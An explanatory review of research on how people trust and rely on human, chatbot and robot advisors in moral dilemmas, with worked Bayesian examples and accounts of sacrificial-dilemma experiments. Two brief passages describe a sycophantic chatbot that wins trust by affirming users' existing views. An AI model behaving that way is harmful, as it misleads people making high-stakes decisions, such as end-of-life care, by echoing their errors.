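# Trust in AI and robot advisors for moral and high-stakes decisions

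## Trust, reliance and how studies measure them

People now ask AI systems about health, money, family and right and wrong. Many use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text. Some use decision-support software at work, and a few get advice from robots. Researchers who study trust in these advisors ask when people are willing to depend on them, how far people then follow their recommendations, and how much the advice itself and its source each affect this. Most of the concepts predate chatbots and come from studies of pilots and plant operators working with automation, and from experiments in which people advised one another.

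In this research, an advisor leaves the decision to someone else. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) covers only systems that try to guide what a person will do next, not those that act on their own.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether her father, unconscious after a stroke, should stay on a ventilator. She could ask the ward doctor, a chatbot on her phone, or a hospital robot that answers relatives' questions. All three would recommend stopping the treatment. Her trust in an advisor is her willingness to depend on it when its advice could turn out badly. Trustworthiness is whether the advisor deserves that trust. Reliance is how far her decision actually follows the advice.

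Trust and reliance can differ. She may trust the doctor completely and still keep the ventilator running because her brother cannot bear the alternative. She may also follow the chatbot's advice despite having little trust in it, because nobody else answers at three in the morning or because she finds its argument convincing regardless of who makes it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, made the same distinction for machines in general, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about an agent shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other researchers define trust one step later, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to the usage here but is still not an action. Lee and See insisted on the distinction because an operator may leave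 an automatic system switched off when she is short of time or when switching it on isn't worth the trouble. A researcher who infers her trust from her behaviour will then misjudge it.

Lee and See borrowed a common list of what makes someone trustworthy from research on trust between people: ability, integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts) and benevolence (having motives in line with the other person's). Benevolence is awkward to look for in a chatbot. Lee and See's counterpart for machines is purpose, meaning what the designers built the system to do and whether it is now doing that job.

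### Calibrated trust, overreliance and underuse

Trust should be calibrated, rising and falling with how good the advisor or the advice is. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

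Too much trust tends to lead to overreliance, which means following advice that one should have rejected. Too little trust tends to lead to underuse (Lee and See call it disuse), which means rejecting help that was worth having.

Trust can also be about right on average but wrong for each task. If a chatbot is very good on drug interactions and poor at predicting recovery from a stroke, a user who trusts it moderately on both trusts it too little on the first and too much on the second. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks specificity, because it is based on the system as a whole rather than on what the system is doing at the moment. They also describe resolution, which is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

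In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A person can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with her. Studies usually count every acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance. By that measure, someone who always follows an advisor that is right 95 times in 100 over-relies five times, even if nothing in those five cases could have warned her. The measure ignores what she could have noticed, which determines whether she should have rejected the advice.

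### Ratings, and answers before and after advice

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used a single question, "How trustworthy do you think [advisor] is?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Taken literally, this question measures the advisor's perceived trustworthiness. A separate question, about how willing participants would be to trust the advisor on other issues, comes closer to measuring willingness to depend on it. Neither question measures reliance, because participants didn't have to act on the advice.

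To measure reliance, researchers usually turn to the judge-advisor design. The participant, in the role of judge, gives a first answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. Most such experiments use numerical estimates, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025) gives the reason: with numbers, researchers can express the pull of the advice as a continuous quantity. They call it the weight of advice:

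weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant reads a patient's record and puts the chance of recovery at 40%. The advisor puts it at 70%, and the participant settles on 55%. The participant has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight of advice is 15/30 = 0.5. Staying at 40% would give 0, and moving to 70% would give 1. Someone who reacted against the advice and dropped to 34% would score −0.2. If the advisor had also said 40%, the formula would divide by zero, so the measure can't be used for advice that confirms a first answer, although such advice may well make people more confident.

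Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice. If the advisor is about as good as the judge, a weight of about 0.5 would be better, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel error. The description of the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when it suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The effect of the advice's actual accuracy is harder to assess, because the team could code accuracy for only about a third of the results and left it out of their main model.

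They found that when the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on questions without a single certain answer, compared with 35% on questions with one. This may not extend to moral advice, even though moral questions can also lack a certain answer. The uncertain questions in this literature are about things like coffee sales and ratings of physicians, and a person may be much less willing to compromise over a killing than over a sales forecast.

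An average weight can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway towards the advice, or from half ignoring it and half adopting it fully. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies with a model that separates declining advice, adopting it and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

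Moral decisions, such as whether to turn off a ventilator, often allow no compromise. Advice such as "you should stop the treatment" is also not a number, so it cannot go into the formula. Researchers who study moral advice therefore tend to keep the three steps but do not calculate the weight. They count how many people reverse their decision, as Wolff did in a doctoral dissertation, or record how far people shift on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". Counting reversals works only for participants whose first decision contradicts the advice. Some people also change their answer just because they are asked twice, so the size of the effect means little without a comparison group.

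Researchers can reach different conclusions depending on whether they ask people to rate advisors or compare people's answers before and after advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than LLMs, but that the LLMs' advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them as much as the humans' advice did.

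### Utilitarian and deontological advice

Much of the research on moral advice uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In one that Myers and Everett used, poisonous gas is flowing into a hospital room with six patients. The question is whether a character called Helen should redirect it through the ventilation system into another room, where it will kill a single soldier.

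Utilitarian advice is to choose whatever has the best overall consequences, even if that means harming someone, so here the utilitarian advisor tells Helen to redirect the gas. Deontological advice is to respect duties and prohibitions, such as the one against killing, even when breaking them would do more good, so the deontological advisor tells her to leave the gas alone. Myers and Everett gave the two advisors similarly worded justifications. The utilitarian one began, "An important principle in ethics is to think about the greater good", and the deontological one appealed to the principle that "killing people is just wrong". The similar wording makes it less likely that participants favor one advisor merely because it sounds more thoughtful.

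The soldier's death is a side effect of the gas, since the plan would save the patients just as well if his room were empty. In the footbridge dilemma, the harm is the means: the only way to save five people on a railway track is to push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the vehicle. Although the number of lives is similar, about 70% of answers to the side-effect dilemmas in Myers and Everett's first experiment favoured the sacrifice, against 42% for dilemmas in which the harm was a means. An advisor who recommends sacrifice will therefore agree with most participants in side-effect cases but with fewer than half in the others. Studying how people react to utilitarian advice itself requires both kinds of dilemma.

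Utilitarianism also requires counting everyone's interests equally, with no priority for oneself or one's family. Psychologists call this impartial beneficence and distinguish it from instrumental harm, the readiness to harm innocent people for the greater good. Myers and Everett tested impartial beneficence with a scenario about a father who has saved some money for charity. He can give it to an effective charity that works in distant countries or help pay for a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Utilitarian advice favours the distant charity, and the opposing advice appeals to special duties toward people close to us.

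Philosophers who accept one of these two demands tend to accept the other, but the link is weak among the general public. A finding about advice to push someone off a bridge may therefore not carry over to advice about donations. It may also not carry over to the ventilator case, which involves both demands. An advisor who says that the father's bed could save two other patients is giving utilitarian advice, and the daughter could object both that it gives up her father for the sake of others and that it treats him as one patient among many.

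### Crossing the advisor with the advice

To find out whether trust depends on the advice or the advisor, a researcher has to vary both. The simplest way is a two-by-two experiment with two factors, advisor identity (whether participants believe the advice comes from a human or an AI) and advice type (here deontological or utilitarian). The researcher then compares the mean trust ratings for the four combinations. A robot could be added as a third advisor. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

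| Advisor | Deontological advice | Utilitarian advice | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| AI | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

In this table, participants trust the AI 0.6 points less than the human whatever it recommends, and they trust utilitarian advice one point less than deontological advice whoever gives it. The two effects add up, so there is no interaction. If the last rating were 2.8 instead of 3.4, utilitarian advice would still lower trust in the human advisor by 1.0 point, but it would lower trust in the AI by 1.6. This would be an interaction, because the effect of advice type would differ between the kinds of advisor. Its size would be 0.6, the difference between the two drops. There would then be no single answer to how much less people trust an AI, because the gap would be 0.6 points for deontological advice and 1.2 for utilitarian advice.

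Real ratings vary from person to person, so researchers must also check whether a difference of 0.6 could be due to chance. If each participant gives one rating, and the four groups are equal in size and in the spread of their ratings, the standard error of the difference between the drops is twice that of the overall gap between human and AI. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gap of 0.6. When researchers report no significant interaction, advisor and advice may affect ratings separately, or the study may have had too few participants to detect an interaction.

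Myers and Everett designed their experiments this way. In the first, each of 1,008 participants saw either two human advisors or two AI advisors, one giving utilitarian advice on one dilemma and the other deontological advice on another. The researchers wrote the justifications themselves and used the same ones for humans and AIs, so any gap in trust had to come from whether they had introduced the advisor as a human or an AI. The drawback is that no participant talked to an actual AI. The researchers also asked participants for their own judgment before showing them the advice. Without that step, a preference for deontological advisors might mean only that most people agreed with them.

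### Calibration without an answer key

These findings don't show whether people trust moral advisors as much as they should. The standard measures of appropriate reliance require a correct answer, and Myers and Everett point out that moral problems often lack an established consensus on what that is. The daughter's question does have factual parts, such as her father's chance of waking and what he said he would want, and an advisor can be plainly right or wrong about those. But even once the facts are settled, there may be two defensible decisions, and calibrated trust would then have to mean something other than trust that matches the advisor's accuracy.

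It could mean trust that responds to the quality of the advisor's reasons. A researcher could keep the recommendation the same, vary the argument, and see whether trust falls when the argument gets worse. This fits the distinction Landes and colleagues draw between being convinced by an LLM's reasons and deferring to the LLM. Someone has to grade the arguments, and graders with different moral views will disagree, but they should still be able to agree on some faults, such as a contradiction or a failure to mention the patient's own wishes.

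Consistency is easier to check because it doesn't require deciding who is right. In another of their experiments, Myers and Everett described advisors who judged several versions of the same dilemma. One advisor changed its recommendation when the number of people to be saved rose from five to a hundred. Another changed only when the method of killing switched from a hand to a pillow, which should make no moral difference. A third never changed its recommendation. If people's trust tracked consistency, they would trust the advisor swayed by the pillow less. Consistency tests can therefore reveal a bad advisor, but passing them doesn't show that an advisor is good, because one that never changes its recommendation would pass them all, even when it should have reconsidered.

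The remaining candidate is how well the advice fits the person's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between recommending the option that a person's values favour and arguing from those values, and an advisor can do either without the other. Their example is a parent who puts family first and is deciding whether to take a promotion. One advisor recommends turning it down, which fits the parent's values, but its reason is that the parent would stay free for a bigger offer later. Another argues from the parent's values, saying that the extra money is a way of caring for the children, but recommends taking the promotion.

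Fit is an appealing standard when there is no answer key to check advice against. Everett, in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, described trust in AI as partly a matter of "whether people feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses". But comfort is a risky standard for calibration because a sycophantic advisor can produce it by affirming whatever the person already thinks. If the daughter's values have led her to overlook what her father wanted, an advisor that fits those values perfectly will overlook it too.

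## Theories of how advice changes trust in the advisor

A daughter who is advised on what to do about her father's ventilator learns something about the advisor as well as the decision, whatever the advice is. She may think better of a doctor who confirms what she already believed, or worse of one who seems too ready to let a patient die. She might draw a different conclusion about a chatbot that gave the same advice.

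Four accounts describe how advice changes people's trust in the advisor. Most began as theories about human sources, so applying them to AI requires extra assumptions. Those assumptions usually determine whether an account predicts an interaction between advice type and advisor identity.

### Judging the source by its message

Most people who hear a stranger claim that the Earth is flat conclude that the stranger is unreliable. Philosophers have modeled this inference with Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. In these models, the listener revises two beliefs at once, one about the claim and one about the source. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for sources that are wrong so often that their claims are evidence for the opposite.

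Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people reason this way. Participants read, for example, that a man called Michael recommended either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. Some read that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, others that he was a drug addict. Expected claims raised the sources' rated reliability by about 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unexpected claims lowered it by about 1.1. In a repeat of the experiment with a mostly American sample, expected claims again raised the ratings, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2 points, which could have been chance.

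In a further experiment, the researchers did not mention reliability. Participants read one claim by a source and then rated how convincing they found a second claim by the same source on another subject. Their ratings were about 0.6 points higher when the first claim had been plausible than when it had been implausible. The implausible claims were surprising, but participants did not know them to be false. An advisor can therefore lose trust by making one odd recommendation, even before anyone has shown it to be wrong.

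Collins and colleagues also found support for the harsher of the two models. Hearing a claim from an unreliable source lowered people's belief in it by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. Someone who saw an AI as unreliable in this way would move away from its recommendations, which would give a negative weight of advice. However, these experiments used factual claims, and people may respond differently to surprising moral views.

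### A worked example

Suppose the daughter is 80% sure that it is right to keep the ventilator running (option A) rather than stop the treatment so that two other patients can use the bed (option B). She thinks that a reliable advisor recommends the right option 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time.

A reliable advisor recommends A when A is right and the advisor judges correctly (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or when B is right and the advisor makes a mistake (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), for a total probability of 0.74. An unreliable advisor recommends A half the time. A reliable advisor is therefore 0.74/0.50 = 1.48 times as likely as an unreliable one to recommend A, and 0.26/0.50 = 0.52 times as likely to recommend B. These two numbers are likelihood ratios.

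Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the advisor is reliable by the likelihood ratio. If the daughter starts out 70% confident that the doctor is reliable, the odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Advice for A raises the odds to 3.45, which makes her 78% confident, while advice for B lowers them to 1.21, which makes her 55% confident. If she starts out only 40% confident in a chatbot, her confidence rises to 50% after advice for A and falls to 26% after advice for B.

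Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, use this form of the rule:

log-odds after the advice = log-odds before the advice + log of the likelihood ratio

The doctor's log-odds are 1.24 after advice for A and 0.19 after advice for B. The chatbot's are −0.01 and −1.06. Both are 1.05 lower after advice for B. The advisor's identity affects the log-odds before any advice, and the advice then shifts them by the same amount for either advisor, so identity and advice do not interact.

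Rating scales complicate this, because a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't measure log-odds. Suppose the daughter started out 95% confident in the doctor and 50% confident in the chatbot. Trust in the doctor would be 0.97 after advice for A and 0.91 after advice for B, while trust in the chatbot would be 0.60 and 0.34. The chatbot would seem to lose far more trust for advising B, although the daughter interpreted the advice identically from both. The scale can therefore produce a modest interaction in ratings, but not a reversal in which people trust the AI more than the human after one kind of advice and less after the other.

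There is a real interaction only if the advisor's identity changes how the daughter reads the message. Young and de-Wit's model shows one way this can happen, by separating a source's expertise from its bias, meaning a tendency to favour one side regardless of the truth. In their first study, 145 participants judged what a character should believe about a government policy after hearing the opinion of someone who usually supported either the government or the opposition. Participants thought the opinion should carry more weight when it went against the speaker's usual side, a result that a model tracking only reliability cannot produce.

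People may suspect AI of a similar bias, since Myers and Everett found that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions. If the daughter thinks that an unreliable chatbot just counts lives and recommends B 70% of the time, regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratios become 0.74/0.30 = 2.47 for advice for A and 0.26/0.70 = 0.37 for advice for B.

| Advisor | Trust before | After advice for A | After advice for B | Difference in log-odds |
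|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Chatbot that guesses when unreliable | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| Chatbot that leans toward B when unreliable | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 1.89 |

Advice for A raises trust in the leaning chatbot more, because a machine that only counted lives would seldom give that advice. Advice for B also lowers trust in it more. The gap in trust between the doctor and the chatbot is now 0.15 after advice for A and 0.35 after advice for B.

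Under the model, advice should also change people's views less when they trust the advisor less. If the doctor recommends B, the daughter's confidence in A should fall from 80% to 53%, but the same advice from the chatbot that guesses should lower it only to 67%. This prediction does not fit Landes and colleagues' finding that LLMs were as persuasive as humans despite lower trust ratings. However, the example covers only recommendations given without reasons. If the daughter can check an argument for herself, its persuasiveness should depend less on who gives it.

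### Agreement in place of feedback

How often an advisor agrees with you can help you judge how accurate the advisor is. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, consider questions with two possible answers and no feedback on which is correct. If the judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. The more accurate advisor agrees with the judge more often, although the agreement rates understate how accurate both advisors are. Agreement is a better guide if the judge gives more weight to disagreements on questions where she felt sure.

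Agreement is a poor guide to an advisor's accuracy when the advisor shares the judge's errors. In one of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, with help from four virtual advisors. Two advisors were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%, and the experiment separately varied how often each one agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who received no feedback after each trial rated the advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and did not reliably rate the accurate ones higher. The accurate advisors still had slightly more influence on these participants' final answers. That effect was borderline in a group of only 23, but it suggests that ratings and influence can differ even when no advisor is labelled as an AI.

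People who ask for moral advice rarely find out whether it was right, so they may judge an advisor largely by whether it agrees with them. A sycophantic chatbot would then seem competent, because its errors would match the user's own.

This account predicts that trust depends on whether the advice fits the listener's view, regardless of which moral theory it follows. Utilitarian advice should therefore reduce trust in an advisor in the footbridge dilemma and usually increase it in side-effect dilemmas.

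### Reading character from moral judgments

Another possibility is that people dislike what utilitarian advice reveals about the advisor. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed participants two people's answers to the footbridge dilemma. One endorsed pushing the man because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", while the other refused because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the one who refused as much more moral and much more trustworthy.

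The researchers also used a trust game, in which an investor hands some money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. When 144 participants each played with one partner for real money, they handed over 59% of their money to a partner who had refused the sacrifice and 40% to one who had endorsed it. The preference was weaker but still present when a switch dropped the man through a trapdoor, so it wasn't only a dislike of people who would push someone with their own hands.

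Everett and colleagues explain this as partner choice. People look for partners who won't exploit them, and someone who says that killing is always wrong seems less likely to harm a partner when the benefits outweigh the harm. That person also seems averse to hurting others. These inferences may be inaccurate, though. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) reports that people who rejected the sacrifice looked more trustworthy than those who accepted it but did not behave more trustworthily in the game.

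The pattern extends to public figures, but only for one part of utilitarianism. In *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested 23,929 people in 22 countries with dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less when they endorsed instrumental harm and more when they endorsed impartial beneficence, as measured by both ratings and behaviour. The prediction that utilitarian advice lowers trust is therefore too broad, even for human advisors.

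#### Commitment or predictability

Researchers disagree about what people value in those who refuse the sacrifice. People may value their commitment to others, meaning their respect and care for them. Or they may value predictability, because someone who follows a simple rule is easier to predict than someone who weighs the consequences each time. Daniel Kahneman raised the worry about predictability in a conversation Edge published as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, saying that someone who reasons from consequences might decide to break a rule in dealing with you.

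Everett and colleagues favour the commitment explanation. In one of their experiments, some partners who endorsed the sacrifice added that the decision had been very difficult. Participants judged these partners to be more moral than those who had found it easy, presumably because the difficulty suggested that they also gave weight to the rule against killing. The effect on rated trustworthiness was less clear, and there was no detectable effect on how much money participants handed over. According to Myers and Everett, Everett and colleagues also found that people trusted someone who respected others' wishes, even if this meant breaking a moral norm, more than someone who followed rules even when this led to harm. Pizarro made the same point in a Newswise release, saying that people like these moral rules for their emphasis on respecting what others want.

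Later work supports the predictability explanation. Myers and Everett cite Walker and colleagues (2021), who found that people prefer predictable immoral actors to unpredictable ones, and Turpin and colleagues (2021), who found that people saw utilitarians as less predictable and less moral. When Turpin and colleagues made the utilitarians seem more predictable, the difference in perceived morality disappeared. This is the most direct test, because it changes predictability while keeping the utilitarian decision the same. But the result is hard to reconcile with the distrust of the strict rule-follower, who should be the most predictable of all. Perhaps people specifically want to be able to predict that the other person will take their interests seriously.

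#### Character or agreement

Most of these participants rejected the footbridge sacrifice themselves, so they may simply have preferred people who agreed with them. Everett and colleagues argued that agreement alone could not explain the preference, because participants who accepted the sacrifice showed no preference for a partner who shared their view.

*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) re-examined the earlier finding that people trust deontologists more than utilitarians. Bostyn and Roets had replicated that finding in 2017, and FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists the replication as successful. In the 2023 study, 930 participants played trust games with partners who had answered versions of a dilemma about gas leaking into a hospital room. Most participants favoured sacrificing someone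 to save others.

On a five-point scale, participants who favoured the sacrifice trusted utilitarian partners about 1.2 points more than deontological ones, while participants who opposed it trusted utilitarian partners about 0.8 points less. The effect of agreement is half the distance between these two figures, or about 1.0 point. Apart from agreement, participants trusted utilitarian partners about 0.2 points more. Features of the dilemma, such as how many people the sacrifice would save, mattered much less than agreement.

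The study used variants of a single scenario, and the researchers excluded 470 people, mostly because of a confusing comprehension question, although including them barely changed the results. A smaller pilot study found the same pattern in the footbridge dilemma. The two sets of findings are compatible if agreement and character both affect trust. Someone who accepts the footbridge sacrifice may like a partner for agreeing but distrust them for being willing to kill, and the two reactions may roughly cancel out.

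#### What character could mean for an AI

It is unclear whether people infer character from an AI's advice at all. If they do so as they would with a human, utilitarian advice should reduce trust in the AI and the human equally. If trust depends on predictability, the AI should lose less trust than the human, provided people think it applies the same calculation every time.

If people think that a chatbot has no commitments to others, it could lose less trust than a doctor would, or more. They may learn little about the chatbot from its advice, so it would lose little trust. But a doctor can recover some trust by saying how hard the decision was. People might not believe a chatbot that wrote the same thing, and then it would lose more trust than the doctor.

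### Different expectations of machines

People may also apply different standards to humans and machines. Malle and colleagues (2015) gave participants a dilemma in which either a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more for not making it. If this carries over to advice, utilitarian advice should reduce trust in an AI less than it reduces trust in a human, and might even increase trust in the AI.

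Findings about robots that act may not apply to machines that advise. If a chatbot recommends that Helen redirect the gas, Helen will do the killing, so people may judge the advice by what a human should do. Myers and Everett give a reason to expect the opposite of Malle's pattern. They suggest that people may distrust an AI more for endorsing harm because its advice could let the human involved avoid responsibility.

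An expectation can also be a forecast of what an advisor will recommend or a standard for what it should recommend. The daughter may forecast that a chatbot will recommend whatever saves the most lives without thinking that it should. Her forecast works like the bias in the worked example, because utilitarian advice confirms her suspicion that the chatbot only counts lives. If saving the most lives is instead her standard, the same advice has the opposite effect on her trust, because it shows the chatbot doing its job. Experiments that only ask people what they think an AI would recommend can't distinguish forecasts from standards.

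One early result counted against the idea that people hold humans and AI to different standards. Young and Monroe (2019), as described by Myers and Everett, asked people about a self-driving car in a dilemma where the harm was a side effect. People trusted utilitarian decision-makers more than non-utilitarian ones, whether the decision-maker was human or AI, and the size of this difference did not depend on which it was. They also trusted humans more than AI overall.

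Bigman and Gray (2018) proposed a more general reason for distrust. They found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in areas such as driving, medicine and the military, partly because people think machines cannot fully think or feel. This belief alone would lower trust in an AI whatever it recommends, so it predicts less trust in AI advisors overall but no interaction between the type of advisor and the type of advice. Predicting an interaction requires a further assumption. Deontological advice may do little to raise trust in an AI, because an appeal to human dignity sounds hollow from something that feels nothing. Or utilitarian advice may lower trust in an AI more than in a human, because advice to let someone die seems especially cold from such a source. Unless researchers say beforehand which they expect, either result could count as support.

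Research on the traits people associate with advisors makes the first possibility somewhat more plausible. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* (2021) reports that people see those who make deontological judgments as warm and those who make utilitarian judgments as competent. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people regard AI as more competent but less warm than humans, so utilitarian advice matches what people already think of AI. Similarly, Baines and colleagues report that people prefer a human advisor for naming the emotion on a face and an AI for doing sums. The daughter may accept a chatbot's estimate of her father's chances but still want a human to tell her whether those chances justify continuing.

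The stereotype of AI as a calculating machine may not last, because it doesn't describe actual chatbots very well. Barabadi and colleagues gave 12 moral scenarios to two older models, ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet, and both switched between utilitarian and deontological answers depending on the scenario. People who use chatbots often may notice this, which should weaken any interaction effect that depends on the stereotype.

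### Weighing reasons or taking a shortcut

The accounts so far assume that people attend to both the advice and its source. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory of persuasion, people who think carefully about a message weigh its arguments (the central route), while those who give it little thought rely on simple cues, such as whether the source is an expert (the peripheral route). Collins and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which a message's persuasiveness depended on the source's reliability when the issue had little personal relevance, and on the strength of the arguments when the issue mattered to people.

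This suggests that the label "doctor" or "chatbot" should matter most to people who give the question little thought, and the quality of the reasons should matter most to those who think hard. Many participants in online experiments read a short dilemma about strangers and have nothing at stake, so their responses may exaggerate how much the advisor's identity affects someone who faces a real decision. But high stakes don't guarantee careful thought, because according to the theory, people must be able to think carefully as well as motivated to do so. The daughter has a strong reason to examine the chatbot's argument, but after two nights without sleep she may just do what the doctor says.

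The theory predicts that the effect of an advisor's identity depends on how hard people think, but it does not directly predict that the effect depends on the type of advice. For people who think hard and consider the source relevant, Petty and colleagues treat the source as one more argument, whose effect adds to that of the others. Source and message can still interact if the message is ambiguous, because an expert source may then influence what people think about it. For example, people might find a vague appeal to "the greater good" wise when it comes from a doctor but formulaic when it comes from a chatbot.

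Collins and colleagues object that the theory separates source and message too sharply. In an earlier experiment they discuss, people read strong or weak arguments from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email in favor of a fictitious energy drink. A strong argument from a reliable source was more convincing than the separate effects of argument and source would predict, even though nobody had a personal stake in the drink. The theory also does not easily explain why an implausible claim lowers trust in its source, the effect that matters most for ratings of moral advisors.

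The advantage of the elaboration likelihood model is that it can explain why people's reliance on an advisor does not always match their trust in it. Someone on the central route, who weighs the argument itself, may take a chatbot's advice because the argument convinces her, then rate the chatbot's trustworthiness from her general opinion of chatbots.

### The four predictions compared

| Account | Effect of the advice on trust | Interaction between advice type and advisor identity | Trust and reliance |
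|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian source reliability | Advice that fits the listener's view raises trust, and other advice lowers it | None in log-odds if identity changes only the starting level of trust; an interaction if people think that AI leans toward one kind of advice | Rise and fall together when the advisor gives only a recommendation |
| Inference of character | Endorsing instrumental harm usually lowers trust; endorsing impartial beneficence can raise it | None if people read character into AI as they do into humans; a smaller loss for AI if they see it as predictable; either direction if commitment is what matters | No direct prediction about following the advice |
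| Different expectations of machines | Advice that meets the standard for that kind of advisor raises trust | A smaller loss for utilitarian AI if people think that machines should save the most lives; a larger one if the advice confirms that the AI cannot feel | No direct prediction about following the advice |
| Two routes of persuasion | Good reasons matter most to people who think hard about them | None by default; identity interacts with depth of thought, and with advice type only when the message is ambiguous | Can come apart when people accept an argument on its merits |

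## Experiments that ask people to rate moral advisors

The theories differ most on whether giving utilitarian advice reduces trust in an AI more than trust in a human. Myers and Everett tested this in four experiments with a total of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the first two experiments, they paired each type of advisor with each type of advice. In the last two, they left the advisors unlabelled and later asked participants to guess which was an AI.

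### The dilemmas and the advice

In the first experiment, each participant considered one dilemma in which the harm was a side effect and one in which it was a means. The side-effect cases were Helen's hospital and a damaged submarine, where moving oxygen to a level with several injured people would take it away from one unconscious person. In one of the means cases, a man hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar with several other people has to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers won't find them. In the other, someone could crash into a motorcyclist to prevent a pile-up that would kill many more people.

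Participants read that human advisors based their views on "knowledge about the ethics and similar cases" and that AI advisors based theirs on "advancements in machine learning about moral cases". Both then gave the same one-sentence arguments quoted earlier, which appealed to the greater good or to the wrongness of killing. No advisor asked a question, admitted doubt or mentioned what anyone involved wanted.

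Participants trusted the AI less than the human and were less willing to trust it on other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. People who consult a chatbot about a medical decision, such as a parent's ventilator care, might therefore have good reason not to tell their family.

Utilitarian advice lowered trust when the harm was a means to an end and raised it when the harm was a side effect. The gap in trust between human and AI advisors was larger in the side-effect dilemmas.

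In their second experiment, with 1,030 participants, Myers and Everett kept the baby and motorcyclist cases but replaced the side-effect cases with two about impartial beneficence. In one, the father had to choose between a distant charity and a guide dog. In the other, an engineer named Janet had planned to spend a week volunteering to build houses, but her mother was now lonely and housebound after an operation. The utilitarian advisor told Janet to build the houses.

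The AI again did worse on trust, willingness and blame. This time participants trusted utilitarian advisors less in both the beneficence dilemmas and the dilemmas about harm. Most participants also disagreed with these advisors, as only 22% favoured the utilitarian option in the beneficence dilemmas and 45% in the dilemmas about harm.

### How much of the distrust is disagreement

To separate disagreement from distrust, Myers and Everett scored how well each participant's earlier answer matched the advice, from −3 to 3. Agreement predicted trust far more strongly than the advisor's identity or the type of advice did. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, similarly report that people's trust in an AI's verdict on wrongdoing depended both on whether it fitted their prior beliefs and on how positive they felt about AI in general.

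When Myers and Everett accounted for participants' agreement with the advice, trust was no longer lower for advisors who gave utilitarian advice in the beneficence dilemmas. Participants seem to have distrusted the advisor whose advice would take Janet away from her mother only because they thought the advice was wrong.

In the dilemmas about killing, however, participants still trusted deontological advisors somewhat more after the adjustment, even in the side-effect cases, where the unadjusted ratings had favoured utilitarian advisors. The coefficients also imply that agreement mattered less to trust in deontological advisors, so people who favoured the sacrifice still had some trust in an advisor who refused it.

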